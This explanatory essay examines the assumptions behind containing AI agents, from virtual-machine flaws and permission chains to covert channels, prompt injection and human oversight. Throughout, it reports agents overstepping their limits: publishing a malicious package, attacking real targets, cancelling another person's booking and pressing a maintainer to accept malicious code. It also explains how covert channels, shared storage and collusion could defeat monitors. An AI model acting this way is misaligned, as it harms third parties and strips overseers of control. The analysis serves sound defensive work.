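In November, researchers read about 127 GB of memory on a server belonging to the cloud provider DigitalOcean from inside their own virtual machine. They used a flaw that a 2022 security fix had introduced, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). The flaw affected only hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualization enabled, a feature that lets virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. Many of the providers the researchers surveyed were safe because they had left this feature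 off. The September flaw, which The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes, also required nested virtualization for an escape. Turning off features that a task does not need is one of the few precautions that can work against undiscovered flaws.

A contained agent starts with control of a virtual machine on the host, so it already meets the condition for an attack that reports of such flaws often cite as a reassurance.

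Fixes don't help until operators install them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that isolation software projects usually had a fix ready on the day of a coordinated disclosure, but that products built on that software could be more than 471 days behind. In May, one product's default version of Firecracker was still among those Amazon had listed in April as affected by a flaw, although whether the flaw is reachable depends on the product's configuration. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also did not count one program's record of zero published flaws in its favour, because they had found no sign that anyone was systematically searching it for flaws.

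Every level of isolation has the processor in its trusted computing base. Since 2018, researchers have kept finding processor flaws that can leak data across the boundaries between programs. In *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, Kovacs (2026) reports one that affects Intel, AMD and Arm chips.

Some plans also use secure hardware, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even the host's owner cannot read it. This protects the workload from the host, which is the reverse of what containment requires. In a containment plan, it is probably most useful for guarding things the agent must not alter, such as logs and monitoring software. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, users must still trust AMD, its firmware and whoever physically hosts the machine. The hardware can prove which code it loaded, but not that the code is correct.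 The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers recently defeated both Intel's and AMD's versions with equipment attached to the server. *Mior* (2026) defeated AMD's with software alone.

### Air gaps in practice

An air gap in a containment plan is usually an assumption rather than an established physical fact. Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed that their test machines were offline, and trying to open a web page from one of them would have exposed the mistake.

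The billing company's sandbox can't have an air gap because it needs a connection to the model on the developer's computers. AISI's toolkit also keeps the model, and the program that issues its commands, outside the sandbox. AISI considers this safer because nothing happens inside without a command from outside, but it acknowledges that an agent might attack that program in future. For an air gap, the company would need enough chips to run the model and a copy of its weights (the numbers learned in training), which the developers of most leading models don't release.

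Tasks can also require exceptions to isolation. METR's documentation for Hawk, its evaluation software, describes a strict isolation setting with options to allow internet sites, a GPU, or web searches run by the model's provider. With the last option, the agent can receive material from the web even if its sandbox has no internet connection.

Blocking a sandbox's outside connections also doesn't remove the information already inside it. In a test of the agent software OpenClaw, AISI blocked all connections except internal routes to language models. The agent still used traces such as domain names in the network settings to work out AISI's name, part of the layout of its cloud systems and the operator's full name.

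A machine that does useful work also needs supplies, such as software packages. OpenAI's package service provided these, and the agents used it to reach the internet. The billing company could instead copy in a fixed set of packages and remove the package store. The agent would then fail whenever a repair needed a package that nobody had foreseen, and an employee would be tempted to open a temporary connection.

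People carry software updates and maintenance equipment to isolated computers by hand. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, probably reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on USB drives, although the plant's control computers had no internet connection. The danger there came from outside, but a containment plan also has to consider what leaves on the drive that brought an update in, and what happens to a technician's laptop after it has been plugged into the machine.

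Air gaps also delay repairs. Daytona could fix its hosts within hours, but an isolated machine keeps a known flaw until somebody brings the fix and installs it. The delay is often tolerable for an ordinary offline machine because the likely attackers are outside, but much less so when the untrusted program is already running on the machine.

### Chips with a built-in speed limit

If an agent gains control of its machine, it may be able to change any software safeguard running on it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, therefore propose a speed limit inside the GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. No software could see or change the limit. When switched on, it would restrict the chip's memory system, for instance by shrinking the usable part of the cache (a fast store for recently used data) or slowing its responses.

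They tested the idea in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, and have not built a chip. A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer piece by piece. Cutting the usable cache to an eighth slowed prompt processing by 80% and answer generation by 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed prompt processing by 3% and answer generation by 80%. Slowing both stages substantially would therefore take more than one mechanism.

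Six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics software, mostly slowed down much less. Each mechanism would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, which is negligible for a GPU. In the prompt phase, the slowest mechanism took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's speed. The paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds looks like an error.

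An 80% cut in speed might have stretched the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face to as long as twelve and a half days, if the agents had spent all their time waiting for the model. The extra time helps only if responders notice the attack and act. The speed limit also applies to each chip separately, so agents that could spread their work over more chips might recover much of the lost output. Chips already in use don't have the limit.

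The proposal assumes that nobody can alter the chip, even with physical access, and that the signal that triggers the limit is as well protected as the limit itself. The signal might come from a detector on the chip, which would need progress in understanding what happens inside models, or from "a trusted authority" whose commands the chip would check cryptographically. Ma and Forzani leave open who that authority would be and when it could act. This is a serious omission because whoever held the key could slow every AI system on the chips that accepted it. An agent that obtained the key might also be able to lift the limit, so the safeguard would depend on how well people protected the key.

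### Cutting the power

Cutting the power will almost always stop an agent that runs on a single server in a locked room. Many people assume this safeguard will always remain, but it becomes less reliable as the agent's work spreads. They are assuming that everything the agent runs on is in one place and that the people there can switch it off without serious disruption.

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through power cuts, and cloud services often restart interrupted work automatically on another machine or at another site. Anyone trying to stop an agent by cutting the power has to disable these protections too. The alternative is to stop it through the management software, which then becomes part of the shutdown's trusted computing base.

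The billing company can ask the provider's software to delete its server, but only the provider can cut power to the physical machine, which would also stop other customers' work. Ma and Forzani object to whole-chip shutdown because of this kind of disruption, and add that it creates a single point of failure. Such disruption makes people hesitate. Stopping a test is far less disruptive than stopping a hospital's computers, yet OpenAI let its ExploitGym run continue for a week after the first alert.

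OpenAI could eventually stop its agents without outside help because the models ran on computers it controlled. If an agent had copied the weights to computers outside OpenAI's control, or had been running on a model that anyone can download, shutting down one set of computers would not have been enough to stop it.

Cutting the power also does not undo what a model has already done. If Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off a minute after it published the malicious package, the package would have stayed available on PyPI and kept running on the machines of anyone who had installed it.

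## Assumptions about access and permissions

Even a barrier with no technical flaw has openings, because an agent needs some files, services and passwords to do its work. The usual rule for choosing them is least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent that summarises invoices, for example, can read them but can't change or pay them. The rule is uncontroversial. A study of how AI companies can protect their models from theft (RAND, 2024) lists it among the measures for the lowest of five security levels, which would probably stop only amateurs.

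A permission describes one step, but the harm usually depends on where several steps lead. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the example of an agent that can read a database but not write to it. Its output may still go to a person or program that can change the records. They conclude that assessors have to trace influence through the model, tools, credentials and surroundings as a whole.

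### Four harmless permissions

Suppose the billing company's test goes well and the agent starts work on the live billing program. Its remit is to repair code, and it is not supposed to see customers' accounts. A separate test service tries out each proposed repair. The company has granted four permissions:

1. The agent may save proposed repairs in a shared folder.
2. The test service may run any code in that folder.
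3. The test service may read customers' live accounts, to check that the bills come out right.
4. The agent may read the test service's reports.

In this graph, the arrows show which way instructions or information can pass:

```
                           live accounts
                                 |
                                 3
                                 v
agent --1--> folder --2--> test service --4--> agent
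```

The agent can choose what the test service runs and read the reports it produces. The test service can run what the agent chooses and read the accounts. Together, these four permissions let the agent obtain the accounts, although none of its own permissions mentions them. A list of the agent's permissions would omit the two that belong to the test service. Removing any one of the four would stop the agent from obtaining the accounts this way. The test service's access to the accounts is probably the easiest to remove, since it could use made-up accounts instead.

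Four permissions can combine in 11 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million, but nobody has to check each combination. A computer can follow the arrows forward from the agent to find everything it can influence, and backward to find everything it can learn from. Both searches are quick, even for a large company. Drawing all the arrows is harder, because somebody may have connected the test service to the live accounts years before the company had an agent, and the agent's team may never have heard about it.

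The same problem exists inside AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that current chips have no mechanism to stop "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to get data out. To prevent this, a chip could verify the order of operations as well as each operation, or allow only a fixed set of programs that engineers have checked both separately and in combination.

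### Arrows that planners leave out

Planners easily overlook a service that many runs share, because it belongs to no single run. OpenAI's package service was one example. On a graph, it would have had arrows to and from every run, so any two runs would have been only two steps apart. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic retired some of its shared internal services and required others to verify each other's identity before communicating. Identity checks help only if each run has its own identity, and OpenAI's runs all shared a single login.

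Planners also commonly assume that credentials exist only where somebody issued them. But people copy passwords into settings files, messages and public code, which is how agents found working credentials for Hugging Face and for two of the organisations that Gemini got into. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, argues that a permanent database password and a reusable network key worsened the damage at Hugging Face. It recommends issuing credentials for a single task and cancelling them when the task ends, so that a forgotten copy soon stops working. It also suggests using a go-between program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it, although this program then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

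Planners also assume that a partner's environment matches its description, as Anthropic did with Irregular's machines. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A company's own environment can differ from its description too. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

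Models, like people, can wrongly assume that being able to reach a system means they have permission to use it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it took to be a permitted target. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas a model given only the false statement has no rule about what to do next. The instruction works only if the model obeys it, so it can't replace the technical barrier.

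### Containment and authority

An agent can also do harm with access it was properly given. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird describes an agent he built on Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes. While booking, the agent discovered that the gym's software did not properly check users' permissions, so it could book classes months before they were supposed to open and cancel other members' reservations. When Bird told it to, the agent drafted an email to the software's provider reporting the flaws and suggesting fixes.

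Bird said only that the agent could cancel other people's reservations, but later reports say that it did. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, cites ABC News for the claim that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list, which Bird had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Bird had asked the agent to move him up the list. The AI Incident Database says the removal happened while the agent was testing what it could do. CoSAI quotes the agent's log, which records that it tried a cancellation on the person at the top of the list and "it actually went through". The log makes it likely that another customer did lose a place, but it is unclear from the reports whether the agent meant to carry out Bird's request or only to test whether it could cancel someone else's reservation.

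A sandbox would not have prevented the cancellation, because the agent had to contact the booking system, and a request to cancel Bird's own place looks almost the same as a request to cancel somebody else's. CoSAI therefore separates containment, which limits what an agent can reach, from authority, which covers what the agent may do once there. If planners draw the boundary around effects rather than machines, the cancellation crosses it, but only a rule about authority can enforce that boundary.

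The gym's software lacked a short rule allowing the agent to cancel only Bird's bookings. CoSAI wants every permission to specify who is acting, what they may do, to what, and under which conditions. Something outside the agent's control should then check each request. The gym's software should have done this. Bird could have done it himself by giving the agent a small tool that cancelled only his bookings, but he had no particular reason to expect to need one. ASD advises users to have a person approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other people.

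Authority can also spread when one agent starts another. The second agent may run in a sound sandbox and still inherit all of the first agent's permissions. CoSAI proposes that authority should never widen as agents pass it on, and that a request should fail if the receiving system can't enforce the narrower limits.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue more broadly that a boundary can be inadequate even without a technical "escape". Operators grant wide access because it makes a system more useful or convenient, and users act on what the system tells them. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but the cases of 2026 support its argument. AISI opened its internet connection on purpose, and Bird writes that getting real value from agents usually requires "fairly generous permissions". Each permission may be reasonable when it is granted, but permissions tend to accumulate.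 Monitoring only for escapes will miss the resulting harm, because the system allows every request the agent makes.

### Who can copy or run the model

All these limits apply only while an agent runs where its operator put it. Anyone who copies the model's weights can run it elsewhere without those limits, and an agent that managed to copy its own weights could do the same. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, nearly all of which attackers have already used against other kinds of target. It also defined five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

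| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights stay on servers, never on staff members' own devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
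| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

For containment, the important step is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. CoSAI argues that planners should treat an agent as an insider whatever its intentions, since it can read secrets and change code. Thiergart and colleagues also class misaligned models as an insider threat. Their draft standard aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It has no measures specific to misaligned models yet, but they expect defences against hostile states to provide much of the protection needed. Under the draft, weights stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, and AI models run their research experiments outside the enclaves.

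The SL4 speed limit works because weights are very large. RAND puts a leading model's weights in the terabytes. At one megabyte a second, transferring two terabytes out would take 23 days, while a page of text would take a few thousandths of a second. Some of RAND's experts called the limit extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work.

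*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives an outside estimate that frontier companies are at roughly SL3, but other evidence suggests that practice is uneven. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which even SL2 rules out. Know-how is harder to restrict than weights because people can pass some of it on in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes.

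Permission to run a model is separate from permission to copy it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release. Schapper (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, identifies them as a group on the chat service Discord. Neither source describes a theft of the weights, which the group didn't need because the contractor's access was enough to use the model.

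Authorised staff can cause a similar problem by accident. A company may run several versions of the same model, some with classifiers and monitoring and some without, and permission to run the model does not specify which version. In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intended. Until a company has such controls, its plan depends on everyone picking the right version. Anthropic has also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

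### The cost of tight permissions

The main objection to least privilege is that an agent with very few permissions isn't much use. Bird accepts that the generous permissions that made his agent useful also allowed it to go too far, but he still thinks they are worth granting. Least privilege also assumes that somebody knows in advance what a task needs, and people often use an agent because they don't know that.

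Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their own limits on moving data might make it impossible to train a model across several sites.

RAND replies that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict. Most researchers need to use the weights rather than copy them, so a company can let many people run experiments through software that doesn't allow copying. This works less well for researchers who study a model's internal workings, whom Thiergart and colleagues list among those who need direct access. A company can similarly narrow an agent's permissions without removing them. For example, an agent that can cancel only its user's bookings is just as useful to an honest user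 as one that can cancel anybody's.

Operators can also separate recommending from acting. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest letting a system inspect records and propose changes, while someone else has the authority to carry them out. This keeps much of the benefit when the analysis is the hard part, but little when the user wanted to avoid doing the work. They accept that broad access can be justified if effective controls exist, and ask for evidence either way. This seems the right standard, although a small company with no security staff would find it hard to meet.

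The objection is stronger for tests, because an unrealistic test can itself be dangerous. An agent that looks harmless without internet access may behave differently once a customer connects it, and the developer will have released it based on the wrong evidence. Simulated websites and stored copies of tools can restore some realism, though probably less than AISI wanted. Anthropic now recommends no internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs it, the company will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI's July exercise could not have met that condition because it had no dedicated monitoring.

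## Assumptions about communication

An agent is only useful if someone can give it a task and read the result, so planners have to allow some communication channels. They usually assume that they know about all the others. If they are wrong, they are unlikely to find out by waiting for trouble. Lampson pointed out that a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign, unlike one that does its job badly and produces wrong results.

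### Lampson's three classes

Lampson sorted the ways in which a program could leak a customer's data to the program's owner into three classes.

| Class | Lampson's description | His example | In the billing company's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the supervisor maintains that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, then or later | A temporary file that the owner can open | A file left in the package store |
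| Legitimate | Channels that the confined program uses as part of its service | The bill | The proposed repair and the agent's report |
| Covert | Channels "not intended for information transfer at all" | The program's effect on how busy the system is | The agent's effect on the speed of the rented machine |

He thought the supervisor could block storage channels fairly easily once its designers had identified every kind of storage. For the other two classes he proposed masking, a rule that the customer must determine everything the program puts into the channel. For a bill, the customer can work out the price from the seller's published terms, as companies do with purchase orders. For a covert channel, the supervisor has to make the program's side effects match the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down.

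Lampson thought this was possible in principle but warned that it might take a lot of resources. For a customer "willing to accept some amount of leakage", he suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry as a less demanding alternative. A restricted form of bill, for example, would leak only a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

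Whether a small leak is tolerable depends on what the planners want to keep in. Model weights are too large to leak quickly through a narrow channel, but passwords are small enough to. The longest run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 34 hours, long enough for a channel carrying one bit per second to leak more than a thousand twelve-character passwords.

The legitimate channel is probably harder to control for AI agents than Lampson and Lipner expected. A customer can work out what a bill should contain, but the billing company can't do the same for an agent's repair, because it relies on the agent to work out the repair.

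### Limits on output

Planners can still limit how much the agent says. A hundred yes-or-no answers carry at most 100 bits. Ordinary English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, according to an estimate the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1951, so a 2,000-character reply carries roughly 2,000 bits. If the agent can choose freely among 26 letters and a space, the limit rises to about 4.75 bits per character, or 9,500 bits for a reply of the same length. A planner who wants a firm limit should use the higher figure.

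The 100-bit limit also assumes that the system controls only the answers. If it can leave a question blank, each question has three possible outcomes, and the total rises to about 158 bits.

Short secrets fit easily within such limits. Many encryption keys are 128 bits long, so one 2,000-character reply can hold about fifteen of them.

Limiting how much an agent can output also doesn't limit the harm its output can cause. Suppose the billing company asks its agent whether the repaired program is ready to charge every customer, and acts on the answer. The answer is a single bit, but a wrong yes could lead the company to overcharge thousands of people. The worst possible outcome is set by the worse of the two actions the company might take, however short the answer is.

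Short answers make the worst outcome easier to find. Before asking a yes-or-no question, the company can examine the two actions that might follow, but nobody can examine in advance everything that people might do after reading a 2,000-character answer. This advantage shrinks over a hundred questions, because actions that are acceptable separately may combine badly, as the billing agent's four permissions did. A bare yes also gives no reasons, so the company has less to check.

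### People who read the output

Some planners assume that a system is safe if it can only produce text. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued against this in their work on question-answering systems. The people who read the answers can change settings, move money and talk to colleagues, even if the system cannot. If an answer can influence what they do, they become a channel through which the system can act. Under Lampson's rule, anything a confined program calls on must itself be confined or trusted, and an employer can hardly confine its staff. Planners therefore have to trust the staff, including their judgment of text that a very capable system may have written to influence them.

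Armstrong's later paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), lists traps, social engineering and dependence among the dangers. Dependence requires no manipulation, because staff who have seen a hundred good answers may stop checking new ones. Armstrong still considers a system that only answers questions strictly safer than an unrestricted one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments measuring how far conversations with 19 AI models changed the views of 76,977 people in the UK. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the strongest models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers checked one model's effect again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of it remained.

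The researchers found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, so a containment rule that allows only one short message would remove roughly a third of the effect. When they optimised a small model for persuasion, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Planners therefore can't assume that a small model is unpersuasive.

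Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, who could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In a containment setting, the person to worry about may be an engineer who already thinks the restrictions are excessive, because that engineer needs little persuasion to act.

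The best evidence on the other side comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a specific payment shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The subject rarely came up, and never did for four in ten people in the stealth group. This only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the stealth chatbot as more biased.

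This is fairly reassuring about the general public but less so about containment staff, who read a system's output for hours as part of their job and may be discussing with it the restrictions they enforce. Their situation is closer to the paid, focused conversations that had large effects. But they know that the system is untrusted, and none of these experiments asked anyone to break a rule at work, whereas signing a petition takes little effort. It is unknown how often a model could talk a trained engineer into opening a connection. In the one real case among the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

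### Separate runs and shared storage

Copies of an agent can communicate through shared storage even without a network connection between them, though planners who run many copies usually assume that each is isolated from the others. If one run can write a file and another can read it, the first can pass information to the second, even if the first finished a week earlier. When *n* runs can all read and write the same store, the store provides *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels. For the roughly 1,200 agents that used OpenAI's main message board, that is about 1.4 million channels.

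Storage can also carry information between runs that each start fresh. The billing company may wipe every sandbox perfectly, as assumption A2 requires, and still pass information from Monday's run to Tuesday's through the package store. This means the team may not be able to count its runs as independent trials. If three of forty runs misbehave, but the later two were following notes left by the first, the team has seen something closer to one event than three.

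Lampson's rule applies here too, so the shared service must be either trusted or confined. The team can confine it by giving each run a private copy and deleting the copy when the run ends. Lampson suggested a small version of this remedy, in which the supervisor copies a file if another program tries to change it while a confined program is reading it. Private copies require storage and setup time. A single read-only store requires less of both, but it is a less complete remedy because every request to the store is a message, and other runs may be able to see a record of it.

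### The multi-box proposal

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) relies much more heavily on separation. It proposes putting several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, with no human contact. Each can post a proof of its own alignment to a common interface, and the others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. The largest set of systems whose verdicts consistently agree, called the consistent group, decides what counts as correct. A system gains reputation when most of the group agrees with it. It leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

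Negozio compares this to a professor whose students blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, and liars who haven't prepared an answer probably won't.

The mathematical version supposes that honest systems *i* and *j* make independent errors with probabilities ε<sub>i</sub> and ε<sub>j</sub>, both below one half. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

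(1 − ε<sub>i</sub>)(1 − ε<sub>j</sub>) + ε<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>j</sub>.

If two honest systems each err 10% of the time, they agree 82% of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. Over many verdicts, the two rates become easy to distinguish. With ten systems and these error rates, the theorem gives a better than 99% chance of identifying exactly the honest ones after about 200 items.

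The argument depends mostly on the assumption about dishonest pairs, which looks doubtful. A verdict can only be "valid" or "invalid", whereas the students have four tyres to choose from. Two systems that accept every proof will always agree without communicating, and systems trying to escape have an obvious reason to accept every proof. If enough of them do so, they become the consistent group. Negozio replies to such worries that very different systems could converge only on the truth, but they could also easily converge on accepting everything.

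The common interface is also shared writable storage. The proofs are in ordinary language, so each could carry hidden messages along with its argument. Negozio offers large rewards to systems that report such messages and terminates the senders. Because the consistent group decides which reports are true, this safeguard against collusion works only if the group has not already colluded.

Systems might coordinate even with no channel between them, if one could simulate another and predict its verdict. To guard against this, Negozio would deny them large memories at the start. Copies of a single model might not even need to simulate each other, since they tend to respond alike to the same input.

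Physical isolation and how to make the systems different enough are outside the paper's scope. The paper also concedes that using more boxes increases the risk that at least one system escapes. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 9.6%.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Lampson was concerned with what leaves the boundary. With agents, what enters matters as much, because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which sentences have authority. The agent may therefore follow a sentence in a web page or a customer's email that reads like an order. Security engineers call this prompt injection. An attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, without breaking into the company's systems.

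In the billing example, the notes that come with a software package might include an instruction to copy a settings file into the agent's report. Every technical control could work as intended, since the agent is allowed to read settings and write reports. The plan would still fail because it relies on an unlisted assumption that only the operator gives the agent instructions. Other agents can also break this assumption, as happened with the notes on OpenAI's message board.

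Text can influence an agent's actions without containing instructions. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 decided to publish its malicious package after reading a document in the exercise that described software one of the fictional users would install. A filter that checked only for instructions would have let that document through.

Developers train models to give outside text less authority, and some filter it, but neither measure is guaranteed to work. It is safer to assume that the agent will sometimes follow a hostile instruction and to limit what can happen next. An agent that reads outside text can leak little if it holds no secrets or has no way to send them out. Anthropic advises evaluators to keep the keys for the agent's connection to the model outside the test environment, which means no web page can persuade the agent to reveal them.

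A connection that planners allow for reading may also let the system send text out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says this and the other cases it describes had minimal real-world impact.

### Boundaries as instructions

The operator's own prompt can also mislead an agent. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope, and all of them included the false claim that there was no internet access. Anthropic now advises evaluators to replace this claim with an instruction, which a configuration mistake cannot make false.

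An agent that finds a working connection after being told it has no internet access can conclude either that the prompt was wrong or that the internet is fake. Mythos 5 mostly concluded that the internet was fake. By Anthropic's count, copies of the model that saw its results one at a time judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, while the model clearly did so in its reasoning during the original run for 1%.

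Anthropic's replays suggest that correcting the false belief is not enough. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence.

An explicit instruction had more effect. Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems that the task named. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without the reminder, it never stopped. These replays began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so an instruction at the start might work better or worse. But the decline suggests that operators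 shouldn't expect one sentence at the top of a prompt to control a model's behavior throughout a run of many hours.

Models do not always stay within a stated boundary. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

An agent that must stay inside a boundary also needs an acceptable way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 failed to find one. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and gave the model permission to end a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

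## Assumptions about human oversight

Technical barriers and instructions can both fail, so most containment plans also rely on a person to notice trouble and stop the agent. The assumption that a human will oversee the agent contains at least five others. The person must see the relevant event, understand it, have enough time to prevent the harm, have the authority to stop the system, and be willing to use that authority. The billing company's A6, that the engineer reads an alert within minutes and has the authority to act on it, covers seeing, time and authority, but not understanding or willingness. An overseer who lacks either will probably let the agent continue.

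### Watching for rare events

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then expect people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and they get little chance to practise them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

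People are also bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour they missed more of them. Bainbridge cited this work when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display that barely changes. She also pointed out that if automatic alarms do the watching instead, somebody has to notice when they stop working.

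A person supervising a contained agent can spend most of the time watching nothing of interest. In AISI's July exercise, for example, 112 of the 122 runs contained no out-of-scope action. AISI has since decided to introduce automatic monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Automatic monitoring is difficult because real violations are rare. Suppose a developer runs agents a million times, and ten runs contain a violation. A monitor that flags 90% of the violations and 0.1% of the harmless runs would, on average, flag nine violations and about 1,000 harmless runs.

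- Real alerts: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

The reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts. Nine flag real violations, and a tenth violation produces no alert. Reviewing all the alerts at 20 minutes each takes 336 hours. If they arrive in random order, a lone reviewer will need about 34 hours on average to reach the first real one.

Whether the developer can staff this review depends on how quickly the runs happen. If the million runs take a year, one person can review the alerts in about eight and a half weeks. If they take a day, the developer needs 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

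A tenfold cut in the false alarm rate would reduce the work to about 36 hours, provided the monitor still caught nine violations. It might not, because raising the alert threshold usually discards some real cases too. AISI faced a similar trade-off with a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand, but it still treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

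Frequent false alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. In the example, a reviewer who assumes that each alert is false will be right 99% of the time. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the ExploitGym run. A history of false alarms would make that advice easier to understand, but it is unclear how many they had dealt with before then.

### Understanding what the agent is doing

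A person can see a violation and fail to recognise it. Bainbridge argued that when a computer uses more information than a person can, and decides faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Even experts investigating the OpenAI case afterward struggled with the amount of material. If the three outside investigators had each worked ten hours a day for their six days at OpenAI, they would have had about nine seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files, with no time left for the 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that the investigators used AI agents to get through the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't believe this agent deceived them, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the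 three, said there was no way to confirm this.

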